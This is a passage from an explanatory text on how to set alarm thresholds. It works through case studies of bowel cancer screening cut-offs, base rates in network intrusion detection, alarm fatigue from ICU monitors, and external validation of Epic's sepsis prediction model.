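By this standard, the Dutch change is hard to justify on the balance of harms and benefits alone. On that basis, it makes sense only for someone who would refuse to do three or four colonoscopies to find one cancer or advanced adenoma. Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues defend it partly in those terms, arguing that the new threshold restored the balance that the country's Health Council had recommended. But many adenomas would never have become cancers, and if only cancers count, it took about 39 colonoscopies to find each one in the band between 15 and 47. The shortage of colonoscopies seems the stronger reason for the change.

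### Youden's J as a way to choose

Many studies skip the costs and report the threshold at which J is highest. J stops rising where a further step adds equally to TPR and FPR, which is where the slope of the curve is 1. Putting a slope of 1 into the rule gives

B / C = (1 − p) / p

Maximising J therefore assumes that a missed case is as bad as a certain number of false alarms, and that number depends on the base rate. It is 1 at a base rate of 50%, 9 at 10% and 99 at 1%. In the cancer example, a detection was worth ten false alarms, so the threshold with the highest J would be nearly right at a base rate of 10% and far too lax at 1%.

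Bujang (2026), in *Guidelines for setting cut-off scores in AUC (AUC-GUIDE)*, calls the index J particularly appropriate when the two kinds of error matter equally. By the slope rule, J is then appropriate only if half the inputs are cases. Bujang also warns that J ignores the base rate and the consequences of errors. For a rare condition, these omissions usually make J unsuitable for choosing a threshold, though it may still help in checking whether alarms carry information.

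### Net benefit, and when to fire on everyone

Dividing the gain formula by B, and writing C / B as q / (1 − q), gives

net benefit = p × TPR − (1 − p) × FPR × q / (1 − q)

Vickers and Elkin introduced net benefit in 2006. Its unit is true detections per person, so a net benefit of 0.2 is worth as much as finding 20 cases per 100 people with no false alarms. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, trace the idea to Peirce, who in 1884 wrote a nearly identical formula for the average profit from tornado forecasts.

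A decision curve plots net benefit against q, the probability at which one would act. It normally includes two policies that need no detector. Acting on no one has a net benefit of zero at every q. Acting on everyone has a TPR and FPR of 1, so its net benefit is p − (1 − p) × q / (1 − q), where p is the base rate. Acting on everyone is therefore better than acting on no one when q is below p, and worse when q is above it.

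It may still lose to a detector. Suppose a test is free and harmless. Acting on everyone is better than following the test only if the people who test negative are themselves likely enough to be cases, that is, if

q < p × (1 − TPR) / (1 − f)

where f is the firing rate and the right-hand side is the failure rate from the D-dimer studies. Böttcher and Felder also show that a costly or harmful test has to clear a higher bar, so the range of q in which it is worth using shrinks from both ends.

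Assel and Vickers (2025) illustrate both conditions with hypothetical figures in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*. In their example, one patient in five has a cancer that can become incurable, and doctors would do a biopsy once the risk reached somewhere between 5% and 10%.

| Who gets a biopsy | TPR | FPR | Net benefit at q = 5% | Net benefit at q = 10% | F1 |
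|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 0.158 | 0.111 | 33% |
| Positives on the "specific" test | 60% | 10% | 0.116 | 0.111 | 60% |
| Positives on the "sensitive" test | 90% | 40% | 0.163 | 0.144 | 51% |
| Positives on the "highly sensitive" test | 95% | 50% | 0.169 | 0.146 | 48% |
| Positives on the "extremely sensitive" test | 99% | 53% | 0.176 | 0.151 | 48% |

Of the patients who test negative on the specific test, 10% have cancer. A doctor who would do a biopsy at a 5% risk of cancer should therefore do one on these patients too, which means ignoring the test. For a doctor who would act at 10%, following the test and doing a biopsy on everyone are equally good. Only about 0.5% of patients who test negative on the extremely sensitive test have cancer, so that test is worth following whether the doctor would act at 5% or 10%.

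### How F1 reverses the ranking

Ranking the tests by F1 gives almost exactly the wrong order. The specific test has the highest F1, although at q = 5% it is worse than skipping the test and giving everyone a biopsy. The net benefit ranking is easy to check by counting, which is useful because Vickers helped to invent net benefit and a reader might discount his preference for it. Among 10,000 patients, 2,000 have cancer. The specific test finds 1,200 of them and leads to 800 unnecessary biopsies, while the extremely sensitive test finds 1,980 and leads to 4,240. That is 4.4 more unnecessary biopsies for each of the 780 additional cancers found, and a doctor who acts at 5% would accept up to 19.

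The reason is that F1 gives a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy equal weight. In terms of counts, F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. On a test set made up mostly of cases, a detector that fired on everything had a misleadingly high F1. Here, with a base rate of 20%, tests that fire often have a lower F1 even when firing often is justified.

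A weighted version, the F-beta score, lets the analyst count recall more heavily than precision. In the example, a beta of 3 puts the tests in the right order. But when the base rate falls to 12.5% and q is 10%, the sensitive test becomes the best choice, while the extremely sensitive test still has the highest F score with a beta of 3. The analyst would have to find a new beta for every base rate, and beta has no obvious clinical meaning. A doctor can more easily say how many biopsies are worth doing to find one cancer than choose a beta.

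### When experts disagree about the costs

One objection is that nobody knows C and B, because they involve discomfort, anxiety, money and years of life, which reasonable people weigh differently. In *Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C*, Colli, Fraquelli and colleagues (2016) measured this disagreement by asking ten Italian liver units how the benefit of treating a hepatitis C patient with significant liver scarring compares with the harm of treating one without it. For the new interferon-free drugs, the answers ranged from 4 to 17, with a mean of 8.3.

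The detector was an ultrasound-based measurement of liver stiffness, in kilopascals (kPa). Its scores were good, with an AUROC of 0.87 against biopsies in 728 patients, 53% of whom had significant scarring. Colli and colleagues put the mean ratio into the slope rule and got a threshold of 4.5 kPa, about the median for healthy blood donors. At that threshold the detector fires on 939 of 1,000 patients, with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 88%. The threshold is this low because the drugs do little harm to people who don't need them, while untreated scarring can be fatal, so the high firing rate and FPR don't show that it is misplaced.

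The best reply to the objection is to repeat the calculation across the full range of answers. The table does this with the counts from Colli and colleagues. It multiplies the number of patients rightly treated by the benefit ratio, then subtracts the number treated unnecessarily.

| Policy, per 1,000 patients | Rightly treated | Unnecessarily treated | Value if ratio is 4 | Value if ratio is 8.3 | Value if ratio is 17 |
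|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 532 | 468 | 1,660 | 3,948 | 8,576 |
| Threshold 4.5 kPa | 526 | 413 | 1,691 | 3,953 | 8,529 |
| Threshold 7.65 kPa (in use at the time) | 459 | 167 | 1,669 | 3,643 | 7,636 |
| Threshold 9.3 kPa (highest J) | 394 | 81 | 1,495 | 3,189 | 6,617 |

The units' answers differed by a factor of four, but 4.5 kPa is better than the threshold in use for all of them, and the threshold with the highest J ranks last. It is still unclear whether to measure stiffness at all, because treating everyone is slightly better once the ratio exceeds about 9. In other cases the best threshold may change within the range of answers, but the people choosing will then at least know which disagreement they have to resolve.

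The units had instructions in the questionnaire to leave out money, but the drugs were extremely expensive. Health services were using liver stiffness to ration them, and could not have worked out how to do that from any ratio of medical benefit to medical harm.

### Setting the threshold by capacity

When follow-up is scarce, a programme can work backwards from what it can absorb. If N people return a test each year, a share a of those who test positive attend, and hospitals can examine K people, the firing rate should be

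f = K / (a × N)

The programme then chooses the threshold that produces this rate. In slides on Scotland's evaluation of FIT, Digby (2015) describes setting the threshold this way, simply by the number of people referred for colonoscopy.

In *Model Health and Resource Consequences of Reducing the Faecal Immunochemical Test*, Whyte and Sun (2025) counted the readings from 4.9 million tests in England in 2023 and predicted the yearly consequences of six thresholds.

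| Threshold (µg/g) | Firing rate, 2023 | People examined | Cancers found | High-risk polyps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1.8% | 78,500 | 6,292 | 7,499 |
| 100 | 2.1% | 90,400 | 6,624 | 8,011 |
| 80 | 2.5% | 106,900 | 6,955 | 9,516 |
| 60 | 3.1% | 131,900 | 7,286 | 11,022 |
| 40 | 4.1% | 178,100 | 10,763 | 21,141 |
| 20 | 7.0% | 301,400 | 12,088 | 28,369 |

The prediction assumes 5.84 million tests a year and attendance of about 77%. If hospitals could examine 107,000 people, the formula would give a firing rate of 2.4%, and the threshold would be 80.

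England is now adopting that threshold. Scotland has used 80 µg/g since it introduced FIT, and Wales has lowered its threshold to 80, according to the UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026). England and Northern Ireland still used 120 in January 2026, when England announced that it would move to 80 in phases by March 2028. The stated aim is to find more cancers early and remove more polyps before they turn into cancer. NHS England's *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers* (2026) estimates that the change will detect about 600 more cancers early each year and require 35% more screening colonoscopies. The phasing gives screening centres time to recruit staff.

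On costs alone, the threshold would be much lower. Cancer Research UK notes that the committee considers 20 µg/g optimal and wants the programme to move towards it as capacity allows. In an earlier model by Whyte, Thomas and colleagues (2018), reported in *Optimising Bowel Cancer Screening*, the most cost-effective plan with no limit on colonoscopies was a yearly test at 20 µg/g for everyone aged 50 to 74. With 50,000 colonoscopies a year, it was a test every two years at 161 µg/g, for ages 51 to 65 only. Raising capacity to 90,000 lowered the best threshold only to 124 µg/g, because much of the extra capacity went to widening the age range to 50 to 74. A programme that adjusts only its threshold may therefore miss a better use of the same colonoscopies.

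The predicted firing rates are much more reliable than the predicted detections. Lowering the threshold from 120 to 80 means examining about 43 more people for each additional cancer found. Lowering it from 60 to 40 appears to require only 13, which is implausible because lower readings should be less likely to mean cancer. This result comes from the pilot study behind the detection figures, which found 44 cancers at a threshold of 60 and 65 at a threshold of 40. Whyte and Sun had to interpolate the figures for the higher thresholds, and got 42 cancers at 80 and 38 at 120. The committee's estimate of 663 additional cancers a year therefore rests on a difference of four cancers between the interpolated figures. NHS England reports over 60 additional cancers from eight services that adopted the lower threshold early, so the change almost certainly finds more cancers, but how many more is uncertain.

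A capacity rule avoids this weakness because it needs only the firing rate, which can be measured without labels. Without labels, though, it cannot show whether the alarms are worth following up. A random draw of 2.4% of participants would fill the colonoscopy lists just as well. The cost calculation is therefore still needed as a check, and where the two methods disagree, the programme should use the stricter threshold. This means leaving some colonoscopy slots empty if capacity allows a lower threshold than costs justify. Where costs justify a lower threshold than capacity allows, as in England, the gap is an argument for training more endoscopists.

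Even if more capacity allowed a lower threshold, the test would still miss many cancers. Programmes examine only people who test positive, so they learn of cancers in people who test negative from later diagnoses. *Interval cancers using a quantitative faecal immunochemical test* reports on 30,893 people screened in Scotland at 80 µg/g. Screening found 30 cancers, and another 31 were diagnosed within two years of a negative test. Lowering the threshold to 10 µg/g would have raised the firing rate from 2.4% to 9.4%, but 23 of the 31 had readings below 10, including six with no detectable blood. Some of those tumours may have started bleeding only after the test, in which case testing more often might catch them but lowering the threshold would not.

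## Computer intrusion detection: very rare events in very large volumes

Bowel screening found about six cancers per thousand people in the first year of the Dutch programme. Intrusion detection systems, which search a computer network's logs and traffic for signs of attack, may have to work at base rates hundreds of times lower. Axelsson (2000) worked out how this affects their alarms in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) still names the low base rate as a main cause of alert fatigue.

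### Two attacks in a million records

Axelsson imagines a small site with a few dozen users and one security officer. Its computers write about a million audit records a day, which log what users and programs do. He assumes two attacks a day and ten records per attack, taking the second figure from an earlier study of the traces that intrusions leave. Twenty of the million records then come from attacks, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

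He counts alarms per event, a block of ten records. Two of the site's 100,000 daily events are attacks, so the base rate is the same as it is per record.

| FPR | False alarms per day | PPV if TPR is 100% | PPV if TPR is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.14% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 67% | 58% |

Even a detector that misses nothing needs an FPR of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At that FPR, missing 30% of the attacks lowers the PPV by only nine points, while a tenfold rise in the FPR lowers it by fifty. Solving the PPV formula for the FPR gives the requirement at any base rate p:

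FPR = TPR × [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV]

For a PPV of 50%, the last factor is 1, so the FPR has to be about as small as the base rate. For a PPV of 90%, the FPR has to be nine times smaller than that.

Axelsson admits that the figure of two attacks a day is a guess, and the tolerable FPR rises roughly in proportion to it. A site with ten times as many attacks could tolerate roughly ten times the FPR, which would still be only 1 in 10,000.

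Axelsson found that several published detectors had FPRs ten to a thousand times his limit. A few came close to meeting it, including the best performer in a test funded by DARPA, the US military research agency. That test used simulated traffic, and Axelsson suspected that the harmless traffic varied too little between training and testing. If so, the non-cases were too easy to classify, and the FPR would be higher in service.

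### Why the AUROC hides the problem

Consider two detectors for Axelsson's site. The first scores every attack above 99.9% of harmless events and below the other 0.1%. Its AUROC is 0.999, but it must raise at least 100 false alarms a day to catch any attack, and its PPV never exceeds 2%. The second catches 70% of attacks at an FPR of 1 in 100,000 and ranks the remaining attacks at random. Its AUROC is 0.85, but 58% of its alarms are true.

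The AUROC is higher for the wrong detector because it averages the TPR over every FPR from 0 to 1, with equal weight. If the site can tolerate ten false alarms a day, it can only use FPRs up to 1 in 10,000, which span a hundredth of a millimetre on a plot ten centimetres wide.

One remedy is the partial AUROC, the area under the curve up to a chosen FPR. Dividing it by that FPR gives the average TPR over the usable range. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, the first detector scores 0 and the second about 0.67. Yuan, Su and Zhu (2015), in *Threshold-Free Measures for Assessing the Performance of Medical Screening Tests*, object that someone has to choose the limit, using costs that are hard to assess. Where staff time is the constraint, though, the limit follows from the number of false alarms staff can investigate.

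A logarithmic FPR axis shows the whole curve and gives each tenfold change the same width, so the range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 gets as much room as the range from 10% to 100%. Readers can then see which detector catches enough intrusions at a low FPR to be useful. The left end of the plot is reliable only if the test set has enough harmless events, since 1,000 are too few to distinguish an FPR of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 100,000.

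The simplest remedy is to report the TPR at a stated FPR. Yuan and colleagues repeat an example by Wald and Bestwick in which three tests all have an AUROC of 0.75. At an FPR of 5%, the tests have TPRs of 24%, 39% and 47%. The second and third tests spread the cases' scores more widely, so more cases score above nearly all the non-cases. A single TPR is easy to understand, but it describes only one threshold and still leaves out the base rate.

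### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots PPV against TPR as the threshold moves, and the area under it is the average precision (AP). To calculate AP, one goes down the list of inputs from the highest score and averages the PPVs reached at each true case. The eight inputs from the earlier ROC curve come in the order case, case, non-case, case, non-case, case, non-case, non-case. The PPVs at the four cases are 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/6, so the AP is 0.85.

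If we replace each non-case with 100 identical copies, the base rate falls from 50% to 1%. The last two PPVs drop to 3/103 and 4/204, and the AP drops to 0.51. The AUROC stays at 0.81 because it does not depend on the base rate.

Yuan and colleagues did the same with blood proteins that might reveal prostate cancer, measured in 83 patients with late-stage cancer and 82 healthy people. Two of the proteins each had an AUROC of 0.85, with APs of 0.86 and 0.80. After they duplicated the healthy people's data until the base rate was about 1%, the APs were 0.57 and 0.06. In another pair, the protein with the higher AUROC (0.89 against 0.83) had the lower AP at 1% (0.04 against 0.23). They conclude that AP is better than AUROC for comparing screening tests.

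The argument holds for rare conditions, but the figures are unreliable. Copying 82 people adds no information about the rare healthy person with a very high score. It also shifted some AUROCs by several hundredths, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to their handling of tied scores. In their other example, a trial of mammography in over 42,000 women, AUROC was slightly higher for digital images and AP was slightly higher for film, but neither difference was large enough to matter clinically.

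AP has a limit of its own, which is that it holds only for the base rate of the set on which someone measured it. For the third of Wald and Bestwick's tests, it is 0.81 at a base rate of 50% and 0.29 at 1%. Even a detector with random scores has an AP about equal to the base rate, so 0.29 is good in one test set and worthless in another. Under a prevalence shift, the odds form of Bayes' theorem converts each point on the curve:

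new odds of a true alarm = old odds × (new odds before the alarm / old odds before the alarm)

Suppose a detector has a PPV of 99% on a test set in which half the events are attacks. The odds that an alarm is true are 99 to 1. At Axelsson's site, the odds would be 99 × 0.00002, or about 0.002, which is a PPV of 0.2%.

### What analysts find in their queues

Researchers often neglect these problems. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common errors and found at least three in every paper. One error is using a performance measure that ignores class imbalance. In their artificial example, with a class ratio of 1 to 100, the ROC curve looks excellent but the precision is too low for many security uses. Another error is choosing the threshold on the test data, which gives an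 operating point that may be hard to reproduce on real traffic.

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's systems and respond to alarms, and interviewed 21 from seven centres. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. The 99% in the title is an estimate by one interviewee from a small convenience sample, not a measured rate.

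Alahmadi and colleagues attribute most of these alarms to benign triggers, in which the rule matches correctly but the activity is legitimate or the organisation has decided to accept it. For example, a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java fires on every old machine that a company has chosen to keep. Moving a threshold won't remove these alarms, because the old machines do match the rule. The detector needs another input, such as a list of exempted machines.

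In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues counted alerts at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The table covers December 2020 to July 2022.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempts | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

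The PPV of these alerts depends on what counts as a true case. It is about 0.008% if only successful attacks count, at least 27% if failed attempts count too, and at least 76% if any correct match with a rule counts. The lowest figure seems the most relevant for deciding how to use analysts' time, since the centre can block many failed attempts automatically. Blocking handled 45% of the alerts but left almost 14,000 a day for a team of nine.

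Four of the 11 successful attacks at the centre between 2018 and 2022 triggered no relevant network alerts. All four involved compromised user accounts. Researchers log in to this unusually open network from all over the world, so a lower threshold would probably have added many false alarms before it caught someone using a stolen password.

### Grouping alarms into incidents

Axelsson's calculation may overstate the problem because it counts log records individually. Analysts don't investigate records one at a time, and software can group all the alarms about one machine into a single incident.

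Grouping does change the base rate. If a group has g records on average, and a group containing an attack has k attack records, then

base rate among groups = p × g / k

Axelsson's events have g = k = 10, which is why his base rate stayed the same. If his site had 40 machines and treated each machine's daily records as one group, g would be 25,000 and k would still be 10, so the base rate would rise to 5%, or two machines in 40. A detector that misses nothing could then have an FPR as high as 2.6% and two thirds of its alarms would still be true.

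But that is the FPR for a whole machine-day, which contains 2,500 events, any of which can cause a false alarm. If the FPR per event is e and false alarms are independent, the FPR per machine-day is

1 − (1 − e)^2500

If e, the false-alarm rate per harmless event, is 0.1%, the detector raises at least one false alarm a day on about 92% of the machines that are not under attack. Keeping that share down to 2.6% requires an e of about 1 in 100,000, the same as before grouping.

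Grouping alarms by machine helps when false alarms cluster. At an e of 0.1%, the site's 100 daily false alarms would hit about 35 of the 38 unattacked machines if they were independent, and the PPV would be 5%. If they all came from four misconfigured machines, the officer would have six incidents to investigate, two of them real. Benign triggers often repeat on the same machines, so grouping can save a lot of work.

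Alerts from real attacks also cluster. The 1,114 such alerts in Yang and colleagues' table came from three attacks, which triggered 12, 1,101 and 1 alerts. One alert in 13,000 belonged to a successful attack, but the centre received 4.8 million alerts per attack, so counting by alert here makes the problem look smaller than it is. Grouping alerts by internet address would shorten the queue to about 1.9 million entries, which is still more than 600,000 per attack.

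A better use of groups is to give them a new score. In the attack with 1,101 alerts, one machine accounted for 1,100 of them within four hours, while the average machine had 0.14 over the same length of time. A threshold on this count would have caught that attack easily but missed the one that triggered a single alert.

Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested scores of this kind on eight sets of alerts, seven from testbeds and one from a company network with a simulated attack. Scoring each alert by the number of different rules that fired on the same machine or address within an hour gave a mean AUROC of 0.87. A weighted combination of five scores reached 0.92 on datasets not used to choose the weights. Ranking alerts by the severity level the rule's author assigned gave 0.72 and was close to chance on three of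 the eight sets, where raising the severity threshold would have helped little.

Uetz and colleagues prefer AUROC to AP because centres differ in how much of their queue they can review. That is reasonable for a team that reviews most of its alerts, but less so for one that reviews only the top of the list. In one of their sets, 44 of 9,186 alerts (0.5%) were true, about sixty times the rate among the alerts in Illinois. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.99 on that set, but the average true alert would still rank below about 90 false ones.

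Grouping alerts can also discard evidence. The monitoring software in Illinois merged many scanning alerts into summaries that left out the addresses of the machines scanned. Yang and colleagues had to recover these addresses from connection logs, which the centre keeps for only two years.

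## Hospital monitors and a sepsis score: alarms that staff stop answering

Nurses in an intensive care unit have much less time to respond than security analysts, who can let an alert wait in a queue, because one alarm among hundreds may mean that a patient's heart has stopped. The monitor at each bed tracks heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen. It raises an alarm when a reading crosses a limit or its software detects an abnormal rhythm.

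### 2.5 million alarms in 31 days

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm in five adult units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. Monitors for 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

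Four nurse researchers then judged all 12,671 alarms of six audible types that warn of abnormal heart rhythms. They examined seven ECG leads, which are views of the heart's electrical activity, along with blood pressure, blood oxygen and the medical record. For example, they counted an alarm for a stopped heart as true if blood pressure fell to near zero at the same moment, and as false if any lead showed a heartbeat. They agreed on 95% of the 300 alarms that two of them rated.

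| Alarm | Meaning | Number | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | Chaotic rhythm, no effective heartbeat | 158 | 32.3% |
| Asystole | No heartbeat for 5 to 6 seconds | 792 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | Fast run of beats from the lower chambers | 3,861 | 86.8% |
| Pause | No heartbeat for 3 seconds | 2,239 | 87.7% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | Lower chambers beating at 50 to 100 a minute | 4,361 | 94.8% |
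| Ventricular bradycardia | Lower chambers beating at 50 a minute or less | 1,260 | 96.7% |
| All | | 12,671 | 88.8% |

Drew and colleagues call the last column a false positive rate, but it is one minus the PPV. The patients were monitored for 48,173 hours, or about 17 million ten-second windows, so the 11,251 false alarms give a much lower FPR of roughly 0.07%. As in Axelsson's intrusion detection example, a low base rate makes most alarms false even at that FPR. The TPR is unknown because nobody checked the periods without alarms for missed arrhythmias.

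One patient accounted for 45% of the judged alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

True alarms often needed no response either. Of the 502 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the other 168 lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment. Excluding those 334, 4.8% of the tachycardia alarms were true, and 0.3% were for episodes long enough to treat.

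### Limits, delays and settings for each patient

Some of the alarms came from default settings that nobody had adjusted. One patient had persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that the staff already knew about, and a heart rate averaging 130 to 135, while the hospital's default limit was 130. Over six days the monitor gave 15,296 alarms for the fibrillation and 15,433 for the heart rate, about 211 an hour. Drew and colleagues suggest that the nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and switched the fibrillation alarm to a silent message. This would apply the same remedy as the age-adjusted D-dimer cut-off to a single patient.

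The hospital had also made some alarms louder than their factory settings. For example, accelerated ventricular rhythm originally triggered a silent message, but the hospital had set it to beep. This rhythm needs no treatment, and none of its 4,361 alarms coincided with a cardiac arrest. The hospital has since silenced the alarm.

For the patient with 45% of the judged alarms, the fault was that the software missed many heartbeats, which were faint in six of the seven leads but clear in the seventh. Under a US standard, manufacturers should ignore signals below 0.15 millivolts, but some require as much as 0.5 millivolts before they count a beat. A higher threshold makes the monitor quicker to report that the heart has stopped (asystole). In 91% of the false asystole alarms, at least one lead showed a heartbeat, so using all the leads would probably help more than adjusting the alarm limits.

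Delaying an alarm helps when a reading crosses its limit only briefly. In the cardiac unit, 91% of 6,196 alarms for a possible shortage of blood to the heart lasted no more than a minute, too short to meet the usual criterion for that diagnosis. Drew and colleagues cite an analysis by Welch in which lengthening a delay from 5 to 15 seconds could have cut alarms by 70%. But Welch used old recordings, so the analysis could not test whether patients would have been harmed. Drew and colleagues were running a randomised trial of a 20-second delay for low-oxygen alarms, with the limit lowered from 90% to 88%.

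For ventricular tachycardia, a 10-second delay would have removed 85% of the 168 true alarms. A 30-second delay would have removed 93%, but all 12 remaining episodes were life-threatening, and staff would have learned of them 30 seconds late.

### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. Early antibiotics help, so hospitals use software to check patients' records for signs of sepsis. Epic Systems, the largest US supplier of hospital record software, built a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 to 20 minutes.

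Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of stays. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports a TPR of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a PPV of 12% at that threshold. Youden's J was therefore 0.16, and a flag raised the probability of sepsis from 7% to 12%.

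Doctors had already spotted many of the patients that Epic's sepsis model flagged. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or about one for every 38 flagged stays.

Epic replied that Michigan had set a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false positives. Lowering the threshold has this effect on any detector, but the defence is weak here. The threshold was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have missed more cases when the model was already missing two thirds of them.

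In *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021), two Epic clinicians add that models need tuning to each hospital's patients, and that Epic supplies a tool for checking performance locally. They also say the model triggers fewer alerts than the SIRS criteria, an older checklist of signs such as fever and a fast pulse. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the company puts the reduction at 27% of patients. But SIRS is easy to improve on. A doctor at Saint Louis University Hospital told the journalist Aquino that "pretty much everybody presenting to our hospital triggered it".

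Epic also pointed to a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina, where its system was associated with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. That result could be due as much to the procedures the hospital built around the score as to the score itself.

### Why the developer's figures were higher

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but for different patients, in three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and with a different definition of sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained on such data learns partly to recognise what doctors do when they suspect sepsis.

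Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the timing matters. Across 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis, they kept the threshold at 6 and varied which scores they counted.

| Scores counted | AUROC | TPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
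| Only those before the criteria and before any order suggesting treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the PPV equals the base rate, as it would if the alarms fired at random. The original model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already acted. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, an order suggesting treatment came before the patient met the criteria.

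The comparison may somewhat understate the model's performance, partly because less data is available early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues also used each patient's highest score, and a longer stay gives more chances for a high one. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, while those with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5, which might explain why the AUROC fell slightly below 0.5. Even so, the results give little reason to think that a different threshold would have made the original model useful as an early warning.

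### The revised model and its thresholds

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had retrained it. For each system, they found the score threshold that gave a TPR of 60%.

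| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for a TPR of 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| FPR | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Base rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases left out | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one in all four systems, and its scores are clearly informative. But a threshold from one hospital can be badly wrong in another. Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and if Emory used Michigan's threshold of 14, it would have more false alarms than it needs to reach 60%. Retraining may be part of the reason, since the same score can correspond to different risks in two retrained models.

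The last row of the table covers patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of evaluation and before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using the model's scores in that period, so the study excluded these patients. At Michigan, the remaining patients made up 70% of cases and the model's TPR among them was 60%, so it detected about 42% of all cases.

The original model's threshold transferred no better between sites. A threshold of 6 flagged 18% of stays at Michigan but only 4.9% of visits to the two county emergency departments in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024).

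Differences between patients, or spectrum shift, also affect the AUROC. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a retrained copy of the revised model on 198,494 visits in Massachusetts. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. In two thirds of the visits, the emergency department sent the patient home, and 0.3% of these patients had sepsis. Most of them were presumably easy to tell from patients with sepsis, and they raised the overall AUROC.

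Dutta and colleagues also varied the definition of sepsis, and the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. When they used only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, a common early step when doctors suspect sepsis, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The revised model was considerably less accurate before doctors acted, but still much better than chance.

### What counts as one alarm

A patient whose score stays high can set off an alarm every 15 minutes. Evaluators may count all of these alarms or only the first. They may count an alarm as true only if sepsis follows within hours, or if it follows at any time during the stay.

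| Model and hospital | Unit counted | Counts as true if sepsis follows | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Michigan | Flagged stay | Later in the stay | 12% |
| Original, Michigan | Every alarm | Within 4 hours | 0.9% |
| Revised, Emory | Flagged stay | Later in the stay | 25% |
| Revised, Emory | Every score above the threshold | Later in the stay | 14% |
| Revised, Emory | Every score above the threshold | Within 4 hours | 4% |

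(The 0.9% comes from Healthcare Innovation's figure of 109 evaluations per case.)

These figures are all correct, but they suit different uses of the alarm. The PPV per stay is the relevant one if an alarm puts a patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay. If each alarm calls a nurse to the bedside to check for imminent sepsis, the PPV per alarm within a few hours is closer to what the nurse experiences.

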